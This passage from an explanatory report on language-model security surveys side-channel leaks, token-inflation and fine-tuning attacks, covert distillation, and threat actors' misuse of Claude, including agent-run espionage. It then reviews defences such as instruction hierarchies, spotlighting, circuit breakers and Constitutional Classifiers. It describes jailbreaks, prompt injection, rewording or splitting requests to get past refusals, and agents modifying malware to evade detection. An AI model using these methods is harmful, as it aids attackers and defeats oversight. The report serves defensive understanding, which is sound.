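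iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* found no indication that anyone had used the attack outside research. That is only weak evidence, since listening to traffic leaves no trace on the service. Other ways of speeding up a model can leak too. Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* (2026) includes research on techniques that generate several tokens at once when the text is easy to predict. Attackers identified users' queries with 24% to 99.6% accuracy, depending on the technique, where guessing would have been right 2% of the time.

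For years, eavesdroppers have often been able to tell which website someone is visiting over an encrypted connection from the size and timing of the packets. Chatbots made this weakness worse by sending answers almost word by word.

### Inflated bills

The recruitment firm pays for the tokens the model produces, but an applicant influences the number of tokens. Providers charge for a model's reasoning as well as its answer, even when customers can't see the reasoning. Zhou and colleagues describe OverThink, an attack that hides distracting problems in documents that an application will retrieve. The model works through the problems, then gives the same answer it would have given without them. Replies took up to 18 times as long on one set of questions and up to 46 times as long on another.

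Claude Opus 5.5 costs $20 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's price list. If the assistant normally uses 2,000 output tokens to assess a CV, each assessment costs 4 cents. Using 46 times as many tokens would cost $1.84. The firm wouldn't notice one such CV. But if it keeps old CVs in a searchable collection, the same CV could come up in hundreds of searches. Because the scores look normal, the firm might not notice the problem until it gets the monthly bill.

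Users can also inflate costs directly, with prompts that make a model generate text until it reaches its length limit. A developer can lower that limit, but a low limit will cut off some answers to legitimate requests.

Operators of ordinary cloud services call this problem "denial of wallet". A website that automatically rents more servers when it is busy will also rent them for junk traffic. An attacker usually has to keep sending that traffic, and the operator can count and block the requests. An applicant has to send only one CV, because the firm's own employees then make the expensive requests.

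### Customisation that weakens safety training

Some providers let customers train a copy of a model on their own examples, which is called fine-tuning. The recruitment firm might upload several thousand past CVs with the scores its recruiters gave them, so that the assistant learns to score as they do.

Models learn to refuse harmful requests through training, so further training can weaken those refusals. Zhou and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, using ten harmful examples at a cost of less than $0.20. Providers check uploaded examples for harmful content, but other researchers got past such checks by encoding the examples. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so the weakness persists across conversations, while an ordinary jailbreak has to be repeated in each one.

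Fine-tuning on even harmless examples made the model less safe. The recruitment firm could therefore weaken its assistant's refusals by accident, and its tests of scoring accuracy wouldn't reveal this. GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model, so these results don't show how much protection current services have. But a developer can't assume that a fine-tuned model is as safe as the original, and should repeat the safety tests after each round of training.

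The examples uploaded for fine-tuning may also leak. Zhou and colleagues consider fine-tuning data more exposed than pretraining text because the dataset is smaller and more repetitive. If fifty employers shared an assistant fine-tuned on one employer's old CVs, the other 49 might be able to get it to repeat some of them.

Conventional cloud services have no close equivalent to this risk. Changing how a database sorts applicants, for example, wouldn't also change who can log in. Customers often configure these services badly, for instance by making private files public, but the mistake is in the setting they changed.

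### Getting a different model from the one sold

A developer who pays for one model may get another, as GTG-50021's customers did. Zhou and colleagues treat this as a breach of service integrity, which they define with two conditions. For every request *x*,

*D*(*S*(*x*), *M*\*(*x*)) ≤ ε  and  *c*(*S*, *x*) = π(τ(*x*))

*M*\* is the model in the contract, and *S* is the system that actually answers. *D* measures how far apart their probabilities for different answers are, and ε allows for small differences from running the same model on different hardware. In the second condition, *c* is the amount billed, τ is the number of tokens the service actually used, and π is the published price for that many tokens.

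The first condition is a comparison of probabilities because a model's answers vary, and one poor answer proves nothing. When a model's parameters are public, researchers can test the condition by running the model themselves and comparing a sample of its answers with a sample from the service. Zhou and colleagues report a mid-2024 audit that did this for four of Meta's Llama models at nine commercial providers. At 11 of the 31 endpoints (each a particular model at a particular provider), the answers deviated from those of the model Meta had released.

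A deviation can have causes other than fraud. Providers often round a model's parameters to save memory, which changes the answers somewhat, and errors in the serving software can change them too. Whatever the cause, the test results that led a customer to choose the model may not hold for the altered version. With ten samples per question, the deviation test typically caught an alteration about 77% of the time.

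Customers of a closed model such as Claude or GPT have no reference copy of it, so they can only check whether the service has changed since they last sampled it. The token count is even harder to check. Hidden reasoning often uses more than ten times as many tokens as the answer, and customers have to trust the provider's count.

The substituted model isn't always cheaper. Anthropic claims that two Chinese developers, Moonshot and DeepSeek, secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own models'. In one ten-day period, Moonshot allegedly forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Some of these customers may have received better answers than they paid for, but their data went to a company they hadn't chosen. The requests included internal code and working passwords from several large Chinese companies.

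A conventional cloud company could also cheat, for instance by renting out slower processors than it advertises. But its contract specifies exactly what it must provide, so a customer can check by timing a processor, measuring the memory and confirming that a stored file comes back unchanged.

### Distillation

According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek also kept answers from Claude to train their own models. Training one model on the outputs of another, called distillation, is a normal way to make a smaller, cheaper model from a larger one. Anthropic calls it illicit when someone does it covertly, on an industrial scale and without permission.

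An attacker could also try to steal the model itself. Zhou and colleagues describe an attack that recovered one layer of some OpenAI models for under $20. It relied on detailed probabilities that the interface returned with each answer, and providers have since restricted access to them. Distillation, which trains another model on the answers, is harder to prevent because it needs only the answers, and the provider has to give those to customers.

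Anthropic attributes campaigns since February 2026 to seven Chinese companies and gives totals for five of them. The daily averages below are calculated from those totals, on the assumption that the Alibaba and Moonshot campaigns ran for the whole three months.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
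| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

Alibaba's campaign is the largest of its kind that Anthropic has measured. At its peak, more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts had nearly 3 million exchanges a day with Claude. The campaign collected Claude's written reasoning as well as its answers, and Anthropic says that Alibaba used the material to train three versions of its Qwen models. DeepSeek's total is much smaller but covers only two weeks, and its daily rate was about half of Alibaba's. Not every exchange became a training example. Zhipu, for example, used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected.

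The other two companies are SenseTime, which allegedly bought conversations with Claude from data vendors, and MiniMax, which allegedly set up a reseller under another name to collect such conversations. If a recruitment firm buys cheap access from an unknown reseller, its applicants' CVs could therefore end up in someone's training data.

This is Anthropic's account of companies it competes with, and it rests largely on records that outsiders can't inspect. Anthropic says it has high confidence in the attributions. It also notes that OpenAI has complained of distillation since early 2025, and that Google published its own report on distillation in 2026.

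It is unclear how much the copying helps. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study in which models trained on another model's answers mostly picked up its style and gained little knowledge or ability. Anthropic says its experiments found large gains in programming, reasoning and the use of tools, from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. Both could be right, since a student model can learn how to solve a problem from a written chain of reasoning but may not from an answer alone. Anthropic has a commercial reason to regard the copying as valuable, but the companies doing it presumably also think it is valuable, since they use thousands of fake accounts to do it.

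Anthropic is also concerned about safety. It reports that distillation can pass on dangerous abilities, for example in biology or hacking, even when few of the exchanges are about those subjects. Claude's safeguards don't carry over to the copied model.

To make distillation harder, Anthropic blocks suspicious requests, requires some customers to prove their identity, and shows a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text. The summaries also make it harder for honest developers to work out why an agent made a mistake.

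The nearest equivalent to distillation in ordinary online services is scraping, which means copying a database by requesting its pages one after another. Operators of those services also have to distinguish a scraper with many accounts from many real customers. However, a scraper gets only the records it requests, while a distilled model can answer questions that nobody asked the original.

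## How have threat actors misused hosted models?

Companies that distil Claude want to copy it, but most of the people whom providers ban want something more ordinary, such as malware, a translated scam message or an article for a fake news site. Every request to a hosted model passes through the provider's servers, so providers can sometimes see misuse as it happens, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all publish reports on it. These reports are probably the best public evidence, although each company mostly describes its own customers and chooses which cases to publish.

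### 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) provides the most systematic count. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, studied 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic banned others in the same period, but only these had enough detail on record to compare with ATT&CK, a MITRE catalogue of what attackers do. ATT&CK lists techniques under 14 tactics, which are aims such as getting into a network or stealing data. The researchers matched 13,873 observations to the catalogue, covering all 14 tactics.

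Most accounts used AI to prepare for attacks. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter write-up of the study, reports that 560 of them (67.3%) used AI to write malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, or spreading from one machine to others inside a network.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. Security teams often estimate risk by multiplying:

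risk = threat × vulnerability × impact

The result is zero if any factor is zero, which makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed. Anthropic's score adds its components instead:

score = threat profile + model's contribution + impact

The threat profile describes the person behind the account, and impact includes both potential and actual harm, so someone who builds working malware gets a substantial score even with no known victim. The score measures how worrying a case is, not how likely the attack was to work.

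The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Requests also shifted slightly, with those related to finding user accounts inside a network rising 8.9% and those related to phishing falling 8.6%. Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers are growing in number and using AI at later, more dangerous stages of an attack.

The evidence for the second conclusion is stronger than for the first. The sample includes only accounts that Anthropic noticed and had good records on, so it is a poor guide to the total number of attackers, and the most careful ones are probably missing. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise in scores. Anthropic also designed the score, applied it and keeps the underlying records, so outsiders can't check whether another team would have rated the same accounts differently.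 Accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 overall, but the scoring method gives such activities a high weight.

### Three espionage operations

The study's highest score, 100, went to a group that Anthropic labels GTG-1002 and describes as state-sponsored. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to break into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. Claude ran commands, stole credentials and decided what to do next, and people stepped in only at a few key moments. Anthropic disrupted the campaign in November 2025.

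GTG-1002 used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts, and several low-risk accounts used more. Guru and colleagues attribute the danger to the software that the group built around Claude, which linked one stage of an attack to the next without waiting for a person. MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue has no entry for this kind of automation. If someone breaks into the recruitment firm and lists its staff accounts, the entry is the same whether a person spent an afternoon on it or an agent took seconds and moved straight on. A security team that ranks attackers by counting techniques would have underrated GTG-1002. Anthropic is discussing with MITRE how to extend the catalogue.

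Anthropic describes the other two operations in its September 2026 report. GTG-20006 includes a Russian speaker whose methods and targets are consistent with Russian state espionage, and public reporting links the group to Midnight Blizzard. GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies and defence companies. The group was particularly interested in drone technology. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the development software for a drone's vision system. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa.

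Claude helped the group at every stage, from choosing whom to deceive to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When a security product began to detect the group's malware, agents altered it until it went undetected again. A new detection normally gives defenders some time, because the attacker has to pay someone to work around it. Anthropic thinks a capable attacker could now, "at least in theory", do this faster than defenders can respond. The group also reached some targets through the companies that run hotel Wi-Fi. Anthropic notes that Microsoft's threat intelligence team published its own report on that method in July 2026, so this part of the account has some outside support.

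GTG-10007 was a group of Chinese speakers, probably based in Changsha, that targeted about fifty organisations. It took students' personal data from an education company and citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia. Claude divided the work among several agents, kept notes between sessions and searched security products for unknown flaws, sometimes while the group's members were away. One search produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. The group confirmed in its own laboratory that several flaws in a major security product were real, but Anthropic doesn't say how many of the others were.

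The February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reports that AI had made attackers more productive at researching targets, deceiving people and writing malware. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* adds that state-backed groups used AI to look up publicly known vulnerabilities and for help after breaking in. The tracker's May edition describes a move to "industrial-scale application" of generative models.

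### Extortion, fraud and services for criminals

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code for extortion, potentially affecting at least 17 organisations within a month. The victims included healthcare providers and emergency services. The criminal used Claude to help steal their data, analyse their finances and suggest how much to demand, then threatened to publish the data. Some demands exceeded $500,000.

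The same report covers North Korean workers who used Claude to get remote jobs at technology companies under false pretences, and then to do those jobs, to earn money for the regime. Anthropic thinks many couldn't have written basic code or held a professional conversation without it. Some of the CVs that the recruitment assistant scores could come from such applicants. They wouldn't need to hide instructions in the CV, because they are trying to deceive the employer.

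OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes two frauds that very likely originated in Cambodia. One was a fake dating service for Indonesian men. Advertisements led the men to a chatbot posing as a receptionist, which passed them on to human staff. The staff used ChatGPT to write and translate messages asking for larger and larger payments. The scammers also used ChatGPT for office work, such as daily reports on how much money they might get from each victim, and some users gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice.

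The other fraud targeted people who had already lost money to scams. The scammers posed as lawyers who could recover it for a fee. They used ChatGPT to make fake professional documents, but their most common request was for translation. OpenAI estimates that the dating fraud probably cheated hundreds of people a month. The dating scammers' messages suggest they took in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify this, and the scammers had reason to exaggerate to their bosses.

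Other criminals use models to build things they can sell. Anthropic's 2025 report includes cases of ransomware for sale, a chatbot for romance scams and a service that supplied false identities. In 2026, Anthropic found a suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters using Claude to develop an online shop for stolen payment cards, at a web address that imitated the French national police. Such services make misuse harder for providers to address, because buyers may never open an account with the company whose model was used. A ban stops the seller's development work but doesn't remove copies already sold.

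### Influence operations

Anthropic's September report also describes nine influence operations, which are covert attempts to shape public opinion. It rates their reach on the six-category Breakout Scale. In the first category, content stays within one community on one platform, and higher categories mean wider exposure. The table shows five of the operations, with Anthropic's attributions.

| Who ran it | Main audience | What Claude contributed | Category |
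|---|---|---|---|
| A Russian-speaking coordinator working through a local radio station | Central African Republic | Scripts, posts, staff contracts and appraisals | 4 |
| A French advertising agency | The United States, Brazil, France, the Democratic Republic of Congo and others | Articles for about 70 fake news sites | 2 |
| A Turkish technology company | Malaysia | Software for targeting voters and running about 1,000 fake accounts | 2 |
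| People working in or for three Iranian state institutions | Iran and several other countries | Campaign plans, manuals and posts in six languages | 3 |
| One person in Bangladesh | Rural supporters of the Awami League party | At least 300 false stories and 1,500 headlines | 3 |

The French agency backed different political sides in different places, apparently depending on who was paying. Its sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but hardly anyone seems to have read them. The radio station reached more people because it already had listeners. Anthropic found the same pattern with staff and contractors of Russian state media, who used Claude to edit their text, which went on air in at least one case.

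OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network. Some posts that the users generated in one batch received tens of thousands of views and others almost none, depending mostly on the popularity of the account that posted them. Using a model makes text easier to produce but doesn't provide an audience. These findings may somewhat understate the potential effect, because Anthropic shut down several operations before they could build a following, and it can't track content once it leaves Claude.

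### Surveillance

Governments and individuals have also used models to keep track of people. OpenAI banned a user connected to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to edit progress reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". The reports described a long campaign against the Chinese government's critics at home and abroad, involving at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. Some staff forged documents or impersonated US officials to frighten people. ChatGPT played a small part in the campaign, and the case is informative mainly because the user pasted so much internal material into the chatbot.

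In the Central African Republic, the coordinator in the table also used Claude to update files on opposition politicians. The French-speaking hacktivist GTG-50029, who used stolen keys, combined stolen records into a search service with tens of millions of entries. Visitors could look up supporters of a political movement by name. Anthropic says one person built all of it, and that it would once have taken a team of programmers.

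A provider may also receive surveillance material from people who aren't its customers. According to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, the requests that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded to Claude included surveillance footage from a user with likely links to China's army.

### Has AI removed the skill gap?

Anthropic argues that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored groups and individuals. CyberScoop goes a little further, saying that AI has removed the skill advantage. There is some good evidence for this. The hacktivist gained internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets. In one case linked to ShinyHunters, an attacker used a single stolen credential to take full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Among the 832 banned accounts, skill correlated at only 0.28 with the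 rest of the risk score, which explains about 8% of the variation. The least skilled users tried about 16 techniques on average, compared with about 20 for the most skilled.

Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon (2026) discuss attacks since September by people using AI agents in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a post published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on 24 November. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the post as saying that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The NCSC thinks attackers now work faster, more cheaply and more persistently, and that good ordinary security would have prevented nearly all the attacks it has seen.

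The two positions are closer than they look. Anthropic also says that none of the operations in its report depended on an entirely new technique, and that the main change is economic. An attack is worth attempting when

chance of success × payoff > cost

If a criminal estimates a 5% chance of getting a $10,000 ransom from the recruitment firm, the expected return is $500. That wouldn't pay for several days of a skilled person's time, but it would easily pay for an agent that costs $50 to run. The firm could therefore face an attack that nobody would have bothered with before, even if the method was already old ten years ago. The NCSC's description of the attack as familiar and Anthropic's claim that more people can now carry it out would both be correct.

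*UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports a case from the security company CrowdStrike. An attacker gave an agent only rudimentary instructions to find a way into a healthcare organisation in Argentina. Within 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited an SQL injection flaw, which parameterised queries would have prevented.

There is still disagreement about how far skill has stopped mattering, and Anthropic's examples are weaker than its conclusion. GTG-20006 appears to be an experienced state group. CyberScoop describes GTG-10007 as two undergraduates, but Anthropic says only that two of its several members were undergraduates. Both studied computing or a related subject, and one had interned at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking. The North Korean workers are a better example of people doing what they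 couldn't have done without AI, although the work was ordinary programming.

Nobody has a comparison group either. To measure how much a model adds, researchers would need data on similar attackers working on similar targets without it, and the threat reports cover only people who used one. Anthropic's claim that a campaign would have required many skilled people a year earlier is the judgement of experienced investigators. It may well be right, but they didn't measure it. Anthropic also points out that more autonomy doesn't always mean more harm. In several of its most serious cases, a person directed every step.

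The NCSC's phrase "not novel" also needs qualifying, because an attack can use a familiar method to exploit an unknown flaw. The hacktivist used a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a common program for running websites, against at least four victims. *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle*, a post by a member of Google's threat intelligence team, reports the team's first case of a criminal exploiting an unknown flaw with code that AI had probably helped to write. A firm can't patch a flaw that its supplier hasn't found. But such cases seem to be a small share of the attacks so far.

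It is less certain that this will last. In early November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that AI was uncovering far more flaws, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in their exploitation. On 1 December, the NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in the leading models changes the risk for all organisations. This warning is compatible with its judgement a week earlier, which concerned past attacks, many of them with cheap or older models.

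### How providers detect misuse and respond

A company that hosts a model receives every request and can refuse to serve the next one, whereas the maker of a word processor that runs on the customer's computer doesn't know when someone uses it to write ransom notes. Software scans the requests for signs of misuse, and investigators look more closely at suspicious accounts, which they can compare with other accounts and with public information. Anthropic, for example, connected the French agency's 70 websites to a single account because the sites shared the same hosting. Many of them had also published nearly identical articles within three minutes of each other.

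Model providers can sometimes act against misuse before anyone else. A social media company usually notices an influence operation when the posts appear, whereas a model provider may see the operation's plan, target list and first drafts. To find these, the provider must also scan honest customers' requests, such as those from a recruitment firm that contain applicants' CVs.

After an investigation, the provider usually bans the accounts and sometimes the organisation behind them. It then trains its detection software on what it learned. Google (2026) reports disabling accounts and strengthening both its security controls and its Gemini models. Providers also send details to other companies, governments and victims, which matters because an actor banned from one service can still use another. They receive information from others too. Anthropic found the operation in the Central African Republic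 after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group.

Bans are easy to get around. The person behind the Bangladeshi operation rotated through 29 Claude accounts, and Anthropic expects more to follow. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probable Russian influence operation that returned after an earlier ban. People in Iran, where Anthropic blocks access, used foreign phone numbers and software that hid their location. Someone with a stolen key doesn't need an account. Each obstacle takes the attacker some time and money to overcome, which probably deters casual offenders more than intelligence services.

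### When each request looks ordinary

Detection is hardest when no single request is harmful. Of the North Korean workers' activity on Claude, 61% was building the visible parts of websites and apps, and 26% was general programming. Examining those requests one at a time would give no reason to block any of them, because the offence lay in who was asking and how they had got the job. Translation for a fraudulent law firm is hard to detect for the same reason, since real law firms also write to clients about fees.

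Security requests that look alarming can be legitimate. The recruitment firm might hire a consultant to break into its website and report the weaknesses. The consultant would ask a model for much the same help as a criminal would, and a criminal can claim to be a consultant. The person behind the 17 extortion cases told Claude that the work was authorised testing. Anthropic now sends some of these requests through a programme that verifies defenders, and it uses real-time filters to block others, such as requests to develop ransomware.

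A user may respond to a refusal by rewording the request. The coordinator in the Central African Republic had Claude score the radio station's staff on their political loyalty. When Claude flagged the political criteria, the coordinator gave them neutral names. Claude also refused to name real people as militants, so the coordinator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. The refusal did prevent the most dangerous version of the claims, which could have led the security forces to act against those people.

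Providers try to judge a series of requests as a whole. Guru and colleagues found that the highest-risk users often looked ordinary in the type and number of techniques they used, and Anthropic is developing ways to detect an agent carrying out many linked steps. This approach works less well if an attacker splits the work between providers. OpenAI reports that threat actors may use different models at different stages, so each provider sees only part of the activity. Sharing information can help providers see more of it, but usually only after one of them has become suspicious.

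### Moving to downloadable models

This monitoring doesn't cover models that attackers run themselves. Some developers, including DeepSeek, publish their models' parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them. The developer then receives no requests, has no account to ban and can't withdraw the copy. The attacker can also retry a refused request as often as they like. Eric Loui, an analyst at CrowdStrike, told a conference that the safeguards of the older models criminals use are "easy to overcome", and that starting a new session often gets around them. Johnson reports that CrowdStrike is following dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents.

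A refusal may achieve little when the user has alternatives, as OpenAI's Chinese case suggests. The user asked ChatGPT to plan an influence operation against Japan's prime minister, and it refused. The user later asked ChatGPT to edit progress reports, which indicated that the operation had gone ahead without its help. The reports also mentioned models, especially Chinese ones, running on the group's own computers. OpenAI learned about this only because the user kept using ChatGPT to edit the reports.

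Still, attackers go to the trouble of stealing keys and buying access from illegal resellers, presumably because they think hosted models are better or more convenient than what they can download, so bans and refusals do hinder them. These measures will hinder them less if downloadable models become good enough for the job, and the NCSC already lists "cheap, capable open models" among the reasons for the rise in attacks.

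Once an attacker stops using hosted services, the best place to detect the attack is the victim's own network. AI agents are currently fairly easy to detect there because they try many things in quick succession and leave traces in the victim's logs. Martin reports the NCSC's warning that this may change if attack software developers start to prioritise stealth.

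## How well do safety training and filters protect a model?

A ban stops a customer only after someone has noticed the misuse. Providers also train models to refuse harmful requests and ignore planted instructions, and they use other models to check inputs and outputs. Zhou and colleagues sort defences by the guarantee they offer, from cryptographic proof to test results alone. Defences that depend on a model's judgement, as these do, can offer only test results.

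### Training a model to rank its instructions

In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank the system prompt above the user's message, and the user's message above outside text such as a CV. In one type of training example, they split a harmless request into parts, placed the parts at different levels, and trained the model to follow them all. In the other, a lower-ranking text contained an instruction that conflicted with a higher-ranking one, and they trained the model to answer as if the lower-ranking instruction weren't there. An assistant trained this way should give a CV the same score with or without a hidden request for top marks.

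Resistance to system prompt extraction improved by 63%, and resistance to jailbreaks by over 30%, although the training examples included no jailbreaks. Almost all the extra computing is done in training, since each later request takes no more than before. But the model also refused some harmless requests that resembled attacks. The ranking also depends on the developer putting each text in its proper place. If the recruitment firm's code pastes CVs into the recruiter's message, the CVs get the recruiter's rank.

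*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) uses only two levels of priority, instructions and data. The developer's program supplies them separately, and ordinary code joins them with reserved markers. The code first deletes any of those markers from the data, so an attacker can't forge one. The model trains on examples in which the data contains a planted instruction and the correct output follows only the genuine one. This stopped nearly all simple injections, but attack strings found by automated search still often worked.

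*SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2024) keeps the markers and changes the training. Each example now has a good answer, which follows the genuine instruction, and a bad answer, which follows the planted one. Training minimises

loss = −log σ(β [log(π(*good*)/π₀(*good*)) − log(π(*bad*)/π₀(*bad*))])

Here π is the probability that the model gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability before this training. σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the training. The loss falls as the good answer becomes more likely relative to the bad one, so the model learns what to avoid as well as what to do. Nobody has to label examples by hand, because a program can plant the instruction and label the answers automatically. Attack success rates fell below 10%, including for attacks more sophisticated than those in training.

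A model trained with either method to ignore every instruction in its data may also ignore a memo that a recruiter attaches to explain how to score applicants. Both methods change the model, so a developer who rents a closed model can't add them without the provider's help.

### Marking untrusted text

*Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024), by Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft, describes a technique that developers can use without anyone's help. Spotlighting changes untrusted text before it enters the context and leaves the model unchanged. The simplest version marks the start and end of the text. Another replaces every space with an unusual character, so that a CV reads "ten^years^of^bookkeeping", and a third encodes the whole text, for example in Base64. In each case, the developer uses the system prompt to explain the change and tell the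 model not to follow instructions in text changed this way.

Markers placed only at the start and end of a CV are weak, because an applicant who guesses them can write a false ending. A marker character between every two words is harder to get around, because it labels the whole text and the developer can change it for each request. In tests on OpenAI's GPT models, spotlighting cut the attack success rate from over 50% to under 2%, with little effect on task performance. Encoding worked best against attacks, but weaker models made mistakes when reading encoded text. The changed text also uses more tokens, so forty marked CVs cost somewhat more to process than forty plain ones.

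Spotlighting marks text to give the model better evidence about where each word came from, but it doesn't prevent those words from influencing the model. Its protection still depends on the model following the marks.

### Changing internal representations

Refusal training teaches a model which words to produce, and many jailbreaks work by making those words unlikely. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) instead changes the vectors that the model computes on the way to a harmful answer. It needs a set of harmful texts, a set of harmless ones and access to the model's parameters. Training then minimises

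loss = *a* × max(0, cos(*h*₀, *h*)) + *b* × ‖*h*₀ − *h*‖

where *h*₀ is the original model's internal vector for a piece of text and *h* is the new model's. The harmful texts supply the first term. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so this term pushes the new vectors away from the direction that led to the harmful answer. The harmless texts supply the second term, which is the distance between the vectors and keeps ordinary behaviour as it was. *a* and *b* set the balance.

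If a jailbreak gets a model trained this way to begin a harmful answer, the text usually breaks down into nonsense. The harmful answer triggers the breakdown, so developers don't have to anticipate how an attacker will word the request. On two small open models, the method cut compliance with harmful requests by about 90% across a range of unfamiliar attacks, and scores on tests of general ability fell by less than 1%. However, it protects only against the kinds of harm in its training set, and a security consultant whose legitimate request resembles those texts gets nonsense without an explanation.

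### Checking with a second model

A guard model is a separate model that reads a request, an answer or both, and labels them as allowed or forbidden. Meta's Llama Guard, an early example, takes a conversation and a list of forbidden categories and returns a verdict, which the developer's code uses to block the message or let it through. The customer pays for a second model and waits a little longer for each reply, but an attacker has to get past both models, and a developer can replace the guard without retraining the main model.

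How well a prompt injection detector works depends on the setting. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) compared detectors ranging from simple word-based classifiers to small language models. The language models did best overall, but a word-based classifier was unexpectedly competitive on a set of difficult examples, and no detector was best in every setting. They also cite earlier work in which detectors flagged harmless prompts because they contained words such as "ignore" or "system".

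#### Constitutional Classifiers

The best-tested guard models are Anthropic's. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what is allowed and what isn't. It might allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A language model uses the list to write many examples of allowed and disallowed requests and answers, which are then translated and reworked in the style of known jailbreaks. Two classifiers are trained on these examples. One reads the user's input, and the other reads the answer as the model produces it, updating its estimate of harm at every token so that the system can stop an answer before it is finished.

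Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a prototype that protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, defined as a single method that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. In more than 3,000 estimated hours of testing, no participant found one. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run, so Sharma and colleagues built a more practical version. On 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts, the new version reduced the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Its refusal rate on production traffic was 0.38 percentage points higher than the unprotected model's, and it raised computing costs by 23.7%.

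The famous result therefore came from a different system than the one with affordable costs. When Anthropic opened the later, more practical version to the public for a week in February 2025, four participants got through all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak. This version was still hard to beat, as participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours in total on the test.

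*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed by checking traffic in two stages. First, a probe screens all traffic by applying a simple formula to vectors that the main model already computes, which takes very little extra computation. Only suspicious exchanges go on to a full classifier, which reads the answer together with the conversation before it, because an answer that looks harmless alone may be harmful as a reply to a particular question. The system refused 0.05% of production traffic and used a fortieth of the computation needed to run the full classifier on everything. More than 1,700 hours of attacks again produced no universal jailbreak, but the UK's AI Security Institute soon reported an automated method that found universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers.

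Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a descendant of this system that guards against hacking. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers flagged requests, so a wrongly flagged user gets a somewhat worse answer and an attacker gets no more help than Opus 4.8 could already give. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, attacked the safeguards for about 74 hours with over 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but it reported 11 partial successes. In ten of them, the testers had divided the task into requests that Anthropic's policy permits, such as fixing a flaw and testing the fix. A classifier that enforces the policy accurately would not have blocked any of those requests individually.

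Tests of the earlier Fable 5 gave a similar result. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that more than 1,000 hours of attacks produced no universal jailbreak. A hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model within days of its launch, but SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that the company denied it was a real jailbreak. Such disputes are hard for outsiders to settle because they depend on whether the model's answers gave an attacker anything the safeguards were meant to withhold.

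### Why most flagged requests can be harmless

A filter that is right nearly all the time can still be wrong about most of the requests it flags. Suppose that 0.1% of requests are attacks, and that a filter catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. These numbers are invented, but not unreasonable. Of 100,000 requests, 100 are attacks and the filter flags 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. The share of flagged requests that are attacks is

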